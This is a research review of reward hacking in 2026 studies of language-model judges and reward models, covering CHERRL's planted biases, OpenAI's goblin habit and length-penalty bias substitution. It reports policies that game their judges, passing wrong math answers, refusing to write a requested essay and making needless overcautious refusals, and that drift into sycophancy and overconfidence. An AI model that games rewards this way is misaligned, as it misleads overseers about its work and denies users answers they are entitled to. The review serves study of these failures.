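The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned from verdicts alone, much like the undistilled judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the policies that the gold judge scored highest were trained by the judges most like it. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons before scoring, and the most successful judges had copied its reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues' gold judge and most successful judges all gave verdicts without reasoning.

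Raychev and colleagues suggest that their gold judge and non-reasoning judges may share preferences, and a small check gives this some support. They had a larger Qwen model compare the best stories from both kinds of policy in two settings. The Elo gaps imply that the gold judge would prefer the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge about 69% and 82% of the time. The second judge preferred it in 17 of 40 comparisons and 25 of 40, or 42% and 62%. Part of the difference is expected because the researchers selected each policy's best checkpoint by its gold score. The second judge may have its own biases, but its choices give little reason to believe that the gold judge's large margins reflect better writing.

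### Would a reader notice?

A person who had asked for an essay would immediately see that the Llama policy hadn't written one. Liu and colleagues found the strategy by reading answers, and a small sample is usually enough. If one answer in ten uses such a trick, 20 random answers will include at least one example 88% of the time. Reading samples throughout training is therefore an easy and effective safeguard against needless refusals, but developers may not do it when both the reward and the gold score are rising.

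Other exploits are harder to see. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school mathematics against judges that saw no reference answer and gave a verdict without reasoning. In one problem about three children's drawings, the policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

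In all 11 combinations of policy and judge for which Wang recorded acceptance rates, the judge accepted more answers as training went on, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Larger judges were still better at rejecting wrong answers. Late in training, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of those from the smaller policy.

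Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that such errors can mislead judges from several companies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts about its answers, in a format that suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterward. After training, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and looked clean, so a reader would have had to check the arithmetic to find the mistakes.

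When the policy could reason normally, it made fewer mistakes, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. Such exploits are therefore most dangerous on problems near the limit of a policy's ability.

### Reaching an answer before reading one

Zhou's results suggest that the order of a judge's reasoning matters more than the amount. A judge told to recompute the solution independently and to reject an answer if uncertain still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing answers, it accepted 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still visible.

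If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate should have been at most 7%. The actual rate was 72%, which means that the policy's answers had influenced the judge's supposedly independent solutions.

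A judge that can't solve the problem gains nothing from this method. In a test on programming problems, writing a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse but helped larger judges.

Arena-Hard's instructions already have the judge write its own answer first on hard prompts, but GPT-4.1 could see both candidates as it wrote. In the screenshot example, its answer followed the invented formatting demands and was almost identical to the policy's. A safer procedure would hide the candidates until the judge had finished its answer. That would keep invented demands out of the judge's answer, though they could still mislead it during the comparison. The limit on false positives also doesn't extend to open-ended tasks such as essays, because two good essays won't match.

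Liu and colleagues call for judges that developers keep updating as policies find new exploits, through adversarial training, revised prompts and rubrics, or several judges at once. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) tests a related idea by training the judge alongside the policy, on the policy's latest answers, and using it as the only reward. A judge that changes too quickly can destabilize training. To prevent this, the method sometimes holds back the judge's updates, and it blends new weights gradually into the copy that gives rewards:

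reward copy = (1 − τ) × old reward copy + τ × newly trained judge

With τ = 0.1, each update moves the copy a tenth of the way toward the new judge. Policies trained with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned to multiply integers as well as those trained with an exact answer check. Essays and advice are a harder test, because the judge learns from reference answers that are only some of the many good ones.

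## Single preferences followed from reward to model, 2026

When a judge and its gold standard share a preference, comparing their scores can't reveal it. Two accounts from 2026 avoid this problem by tracing one known preference from the reward to the trained model. In the first, researchers planted the preference. The second began when people noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

### A bonus for one feature

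Wang and colleagues call their setup CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. Two judges, both Qwen3.5-27B, read every response. One marks it against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other checks only whether it has a chosen feature. The policy then receives

proxy reward = clean score + δ × b

where b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs δ was 0.5, so a response with the feature and a clean score of 0.4 earned more than a response without it that scored 0.85. "Clean" means only that the score leaves out the planted bonus, since the first judge may have biases of its own. Two of the researchers re-marked responses from 24 randomly chosen steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

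The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO either to follow instructions or to answer HealthBench's medical questions. They tested four features with one run per task, for eight runs in total. One feature was word choice, such as "empower" in the instruction task and an invitation to "feel free" to ask more in the medical task. The other three were explicit self-praise, a fixed three-part layout, and warm closings such as blessings.

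In six runs, the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. The policy never adopted warm closings in the instruction task or the layout in the medical task.

### Dating the start of the hacking

The average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score equals the bonus δ times the share of responses that receive it from the second judge. With δ = 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses received the bonus. The first judge's mistakes don't affect the gap, because they enter both scores equally.

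Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the first step that passed two thresholds. The first was a minimum gap, for which they tried 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The second was the minimum share of top responses (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) in which a text search found the feature, for which they tried 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each of the 12 combinations gave a date, and the researchers used the most common one. The second threshold alone would have been too easy to pass, since a response with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as a top response.

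| Task and feature | Odds ratio with success, first 60 steps | Onset step (range over thresholds) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, warm closings | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| Medicine, words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| Instructions, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

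### Features that accompany good answers

The researchers call a bias more "discoverable" if the policy adopts it sooner. They explain the differences in discoverability by the odds ratio in the table, which measures whether a feature tended to occur in successful responses early in training.

Suppose 100 responses succeed, which the researchers define as a clean score above 0.5, and 100 fail. If 8 of the successes and 14 of the failures contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 8/92, or 0.087, among the successes and 14/86, or 0.163, among the failures. Dividing 0.087 by 0.163 gives 0.53, the ratio for self-praise in the instruction task. A ratio above 1 would mean self-praise tended to accompany success.

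In each of the two tasks, the three features started in order of their odds ratios, highest first. If odds ratio and starting time were unrelated, this order would appear in both tasks by chance one time in 36. The proposed explanation is that the clean score already reinforces features that come with good answers, so these features spread before the bonus has much effect.

Soubki and colleagues saw such an effect without any bonus. When the hints in their arithmetic problems were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs at each level ended with a model that followed almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end.

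But the odds ratio is probably not the main reason self-praise started so late. In the example, 36% of the responses with self-praise succeed, compared with 52% of the others. Other things being equal, this lowers the average clean score of responses with self-praise by at most 0.15, while the bonus adds 0.5. A reduction of that size could slow the feature's growth but could hardly delay the onset from step 68 to step 478. Each feature's initial frequency may matter more, as it did for the loopholes that Lyu and colleagues studied, and the CHERRL runs didn't hold it fixed.

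Runs with other bonus sizes weaken the link further. The paper's own figures contradict its report that the link held at every size. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the layout in the instruction task had a higher odds ratio than the words in the medical task, yet its onset came 183 and 192 steps later, respectively.

### A layout that was hard to produce

The researchers use "exploitability" to mean how fast a bias spreads once the policy has found it. In five of the six hacked runs, the feature's share of responses rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, but the layout spread much more slowly.

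To find out why, they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times. It produced the requested words every time, warm closings 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. A policy that often fails to produce a feature on request has to learn how to produce it as well as when to use it.

The main effect of a larger bonus was an earlier onset. Raising δ from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 moved the onset for words in the medical task from step 133 to 91 and then to 70. For the layout, it moved from 316 to 301 and then to 262. Once the layout had reached 20% of responses, it took about 140 more steps to reach 30%, whatever the bonus. The medical words went from 20% to 60% in 29, 18 and 20 steps, respectively, at the three bonuses.

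GRPO's rescaling may partly explain this, because it largely cancels any further increase in an already large bonus. These results suggest that making a judge somewhat less biased may delay reward hacking but not prevent it, at least for biases this strong.

### What the policies lost

Wang and colleagues tested the trained policies on HealthBench, Arena-Hard and IFBench, a test of instruction following.

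| Policy | Trained on instructions: IFBench, Arena-Hard | Trained on medicine: HealthBench, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7, 10.3 | 42.8, 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3, 8.5 | 47.4, 10.6 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3, 9.5 | 44.4, 10.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7, 10.5 | 36.1, 8.5 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3, 7.0 | no hacking |
| Bonus for warm closings | no hacking | 43.2, 10.7 |

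Every hacked policy did worse at its own task than the policy trained on the clean score alone. The medical policy still finished slightly above the untrained model when the feature was warm closings or favored words, but self-praise left both policies well below it.

Some of this damage did not show up in Arena-Hard scores. The instruction policy that learned to praise itself scored worst on IFBench but best of its group on Arena-Hard, though the Arena-Hard scores are close together. The researchers suggest that some of the learned habits match the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge.

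### Goblins in ChatGPT

The preference in the second case arose by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, and the company traced the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

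ChatGPT then let users choose a personality. One of them, "Nerdy", had a prompt that described an enthusiastic mentor with a playful way of speaking. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Dividing mentions by responses, Nerdy had about 78 times as many goblins per response as the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A prompt that asks for playful language could produce many goblins without any fault in training, so the concentration alone doesn't show that the reward was the cause. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. One reward stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

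In its account, OpenAI describes this reward only as a signal originally designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It doesn't say whether the scores came from a prompted judge, a reward model trained on people's choices, or something else. It also doesn't say how large the uplift was or how much weight this signal had among the other rewards. The case is therefore evidence about preferences in rewards generally, not about AI judges in particular.

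The audit also doesn't show whether the reward favored the creatures themselves. Outputs with a goblin may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have been higher for that reason. Under the covariance rule, goblins would become more common either way. Rescoring outputs with the goblin removed would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar audit on the six hacked runs, where they knew when the hacking began. They gave a language-model agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy rewards, but hid the clean scores and the planted bonus. By comparing early and late steps, the agent dated the onset of hacking to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which examined each sampled step separately, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure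 how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Beyond the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if mentions tripled from 3% to 9% of Nerdy responses, they might have gone from 0.04% to 0.12% of other responses. Because these words are rare, their odds also rose by about the same factor in both settings.

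The incident prompted an experiment with smaller models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, then counted goblin mentions under many system prompts. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, instead of reinforcement learning.

| Training on goblin answers | Mentions under the persona prompts | Mentions in other contexts |
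|---|---|---|
| Under a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned under a persona prompt appeared almost only under that prompt. But if the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt, further training under a persona prompt also made it more common in other contexts, raising its rate from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, so the effects of training that changes this persona would spread widely. In support, they found that habits tended to spread less when the model's internal state under the training prompt was further from its default state.

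The first row's apparent conflict with what happened in ChatGPT may partly reflect different measures. A rise to 0.4% is small in absolute terms but could be a very large relative increase if the original model almost never mentioned goblins. Goblin mentions in ChatGPT were also increasing by GPT-5.1, so later training under the Nerdy prompt may have strengthened a habit already partly present elsewhere.

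### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

The habit could also spread through reused data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of these outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model mentions goblins more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

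Reuse changes where the next round of reinforcement learning begins. Suppose each round triples the odds that an answer mentions a goblin. If every model starts with goblins in 0.1% of its answers, every model ends at 0.3%. If each model starts where the last one ended, the third ends at 2.6%. A KL penalty doesn't stop this accumulation, because each round measures drift from a reference policy that already includes the increase from earlier rounds.

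Imitation alone would preserve the habit without strengthening it. The habit grows if a reward keeps favoring it, or if developers reuse the highest-scoring outputs and mentioning goblins raises the score. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from the reused data.

GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause. The model launched without a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so removing the personality from the product hadn't ended the habit.

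### Repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as other users, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention these creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). An instruction like this doesn't change the model's weights, and it may not suppress the habit completely. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept every harmful request, then told it in a system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26%, while the original model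 accepted none.

Filtering for particular words can't catch a tic that nobody has listed, and some habits may pass through data that never mentions them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites earlier work in which filtering the data did not stop one model from passing a trait to another. Its own experiments gave a model a preference for owls, then trained ten successive generations, each on number sequences written by the one before. But it also cites work in which the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether goblins could return this way.

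Another approach is to confine the habit during training. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers under its default prompt close to the original model's. When they taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed high, at 61%. They also tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems with a grader that the policy could trick. Under the training prompt, the share of answers that tricked the grader fell from 50% to 0.2%, and the policy kept most of its gain in accuracy. They haven't tested the penalty with a reward for style.

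Developers can also look for such preferences before a policy exploits them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chatbots in production, describes developers who routinely compare how often features such as emoji occur in preferred and rejected responses. They also track these features after each stage of training. A check like this would have flagged goblins only if they were among the features being counted.

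### What each case leaves out

CHERRL includes a policy trained on the same clean score without the bonus, so Wang and colleagues can attribute a loss of ability to one preference. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the Nerdy reward, and many things presumably changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so the number of goblins that would have appeared anyway is unknown.

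But CHERRL's bonus is half the width of the rubric scale, and its runs follow one small policy through one task at a time. They can't show what happens when a model works under many prompts or when its answers train a successor. The goblin case shows both, with a preference that nobody planned and people noticed only gradually. OpenAI doesn't report any loss of ability, and says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming.

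An unplanned preference can also appear in most of a policy's answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for clinical counseling on a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. Over 200 steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. A second policy, trained to write stories, came to use "galactic" in almost all of them. Repeated patterns also appeared in the policies' reasoning, which the reward models never scored.

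## Pressure that moves from one bias to another, 2026

Developers who find an unwanted preference in a reward model can subtract it from the reward, but the policy may then shift toward another trait the model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They tested for it with one of the simplest corrections, a fixed penalty for length.

### Twelve runs with a length penalty

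They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on ordinary user requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series scored the answers, and the policy received

reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points. The researchers tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each.

They then gave each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

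| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

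The penalty shortened the answers, but at λ = 8 the policies' trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while their stated confidence rose slightly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this. The runs without a penalty showed no such decline in accuracy, so the penalty caused it.

Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 points to 43, and falling accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points. Accuracy would also fall if the penalized policies refused to answer more often. The researchers consider an increase in refusals unlikely but didn't measure it.

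The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error is only about 1.6 points, so the four policies must have differed a lot in accuracy.

The penalty was also harsh. Even the weaker version here was about ten times Huang and colleagues' fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, which comes to about 0.4 points per 100 tokens, although reward models differ in scale. There was also little growth in length to correct, since training capped answers at 256 tokens and the average rose by only 12 tokens without a penalty. At λ = 4, which brought answers back to about their original length, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of statistical significance. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below that length.

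### Two features that move together

A small example shows how removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose the reference policy's answers vary in length and in how confident they sound, with both features following bell curves. The reward model adds 0.04 for each standard deviation of length and 0.04 for each standard deviation of confidence, and β is also 0.04. Longer answers contain more hedging, so the two features have a correlation of −0.5. The optimal policy then shifts the averages by

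length: (length bonus + correlation × confidence bonus) / β

confidence: (confidence bonus + correlation × length bonus) / β

Both shifts are 0.5 standard deviations.

Now a developer estimates the length bonus on a fixed test set and subtracts it. On that test set, the corrected reward no longer depends on length and depends on confidence exactly as much as before, so the correction seems to have removed only the length bias.

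But in the policy trained on the corrected reward, confidence rises by 1.0 standard deviation instead of 0.5. The length bonus had limited the rise in confidence because it favored long, hedged answers. Length falls to 0.5 standard deviations below the reference average because the remaining confidence bonus favors short answers.

In this model, subtracting the length bonus changes the average of any other feature by

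−(correlation with length) × length bonus / β

Confidence therefore rises only if confident answers tend to be shorter. If they tended to be longer, the same correction would reduce both.

Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models write more when they are unsure and that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers. They didn't measure the correlation between length and uncertainty in their own policy's answers, or test whether the reward model favored the more confident ones. Their trivia test measured a stated probability, while the reward presumably depended on the tone of ordinary answers. The example plausibly explains their result, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

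Length is also linked to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. The researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement. In the training runs, though, the policy showed no clear trend in how often it abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them.

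### Success, substitution, overcorrection or no effect

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any other "spurious" feature changed. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the other features are known.

The table adds quality to the example as a third feature. The correction removes the same length bonus in every row, and only the correlations among the reference policy's answers differ. Changes are in standard deviations.

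| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In a contaminated success, quality improves but another bias changes too, so a developer who sees only the improvement will miss the change in bias. Substitution also includes cases in which another feature changes and quality stays the same.

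Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction would help, or because the feature carried real information about quality, in which case even a weak correction does harm. The developer can tell which by testing corrections of several strengths.

The definition of substitution counts any change in another spurious feature, even a reduction, so a length correction that also made a policy less overconfident could qualify if quality didn't improve. A developer would want to know the direction of the change as well as its size.

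### Why no score on a fixed test set is enough

The table also shows the idea behind the researchers' main proof. Every row can have the same reward model, correction and test set, so any score computed from them, including ranking accuracy and the remaining correlation with length, is also the same. The outcomes still differ because the reference policies differ, and the test set contains no information about those policies.

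Knowing the true quality of every test answer doesn't help, because those values are also the same in every row. They show how good the test answers are but not which answers the trained policy will write. Adding more features or test answers doesn't help either, unless the new answers come from that policy.

The proof shows that fixed scores can fail completely, but not how often they mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues optimized policies against ten reward models of varying quality, using other reward models as the gold standard. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy on a fixed test was therefore informative but far from decisive.

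However, if the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

Measuring the trained policies does separate the outcomes. This second proof is short because the researchers define the outcomes by changes in average quality and average features, so those averages are enough to identify the outcome. In practice, true quality is the hardest part to measure. Lamparth and colleagues used TriviaQA accuracy as a stand-in, which mostly measures factual recall.

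The choice of test set can also change the correction itself. In a simulation whose reward included the square of length, shifting the test set's average length by 1.5 standard deviations changed the estimated length bonus from 1.0 to −1.4 and the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

### Five reward models, two corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also examined the two published length corrections that earlier tests had compared on five reward models: Huang and colleagues' regression and Fein and colleagues' removal of a direction from the activations. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts. The length-adjusted win rates compare the picks made with each correction to those made without it.

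| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length within prompts: original, regression, direction removed | Win rate: regression, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168, +0.048, +0.005 | 50.4%, 54.4% |
| AllenAI's Llama-based model | −0.061, −0.099, −0.011 | 48.7%, 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134, −0.065, +0.087 | 50.1%, 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065, −0.138, +0.032 | 48.2%, 51.7% |
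| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088, −0.228, +0.041 | 51.2%, 51.8% |

The regression removed nearly all the length bias in pooled answers. But among answers to the same prompt, it turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. It also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy in choosing answers to grade-school math problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Even the correlation within prompts predicted the win rate poorly. Removing the direction left the AllenAI model almost neutral about length, yet its win rate was the lowest in the table. The regression overshot most with the smallest Skywork model, yet that model's win rate rose slightly. Most of the differences are small, and the researchers didn't measure other features of the chosen answers, so they can't say whether the losses came from overcorrection or substitution.

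### Missing measurements in 30 published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. Five found evidence of lower quality in at least one setting, including the two corrections above. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't check a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's true quality.

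One of the five is Park and colleagues' length term for DPO. With β = 0.05, it lowered the win rate on forum summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the decline statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The review mostly shows a gap in measurement, since none of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO runs. A correction that produced better answers may well have worked without strengthening another bias, and ODIN's gains with human raters are still evidence that it works.

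Some earlier experiments contain hints of substitution. Miao and colleagues used a fixed length penalty in PPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which the penalty didn't address. They showed the refusals with examples but didn't compare refusal rates with those of unpenalized policies. Wu and colleagues gave more weight to relevance in a reward that also scored factuality and completeness. Answers became shorter, and both other scores fell.

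A length penalty doesn't always have serious side effects. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a write-up on the forum LessWrong, describes GRPO runs that penalized the length of written reasoning in mathematics, using models such as Qwen3-4B. The reasoning became more faithful on a test that plants hints in questions. It also reports some laziness and shortcuts but describes the side effects as not too concerning. Reasoning about mathematics differs enough from answering general requests that these results don't contradict the Llama runs.

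### Checks that use the optimized policy

Lamparth and colleagues' first recommendation is to optimize against the corrected reward before trusting it. Developers can do this with a short training run or, using less compute, with best-of-N sampling. They should then report changes in the answers' quality, measured independently of the reward, and in at least their length, confidence and sycophancy.

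They also recommend testing with at least two reference policies from different model families, because the correlations that determine the outcome can differ from one policy to another. Their own training demonstration doesn't meet this standard, since it used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

Another check is to compare the spread of the reward before and after the correction. If the correction shrinks every score difference, an apparent improvement might come from weaker optimization rather than from removing a bias. This check matters most for methods that use raw scores, without GRPO's rescaling.

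### Correcting several features at once

In the two-feature example, subtracting the confidence bonus along with the length bonus would stop both features from drifting, provided neither is correlated with quality. But a third feature that the reward model rewards could then drift as confidence did. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that testing a correction for several features can at most show that there is no substitution among the features measured.

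Some methods reduce bias without specifying which features to target. A 2025 method called RRM adds training pairs in which a response written for a different prompt always loses, however long or well formatted it is. This makes the reward model less likely to learn to favor features unrelated to the prompt. Policies trained with DPO on its rewards won 52.5% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for policies trained on the ordinary reward model's rewards, and their answers were shorter. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Length was the only surface feature measured in the policies' answers, so the results can't rule out a shift to other biases.

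CROME, from 2026, has a language model identify what makes an answer good, then uses these criteria to generate training pairs that teach the reward model to ignore everything else. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. In best-of-N tests, the chosen answers refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often. The researchers found this small drawback only because they measured refusals.

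Automated searches can suggest more features to measure, including some that few developers would think of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy examined the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used for training. They tested 17 candidate attributes by rewriting answers to add one at a time without changing the length. The reward model favored ten that a frontier judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A policy won't necessarily learn all of these.
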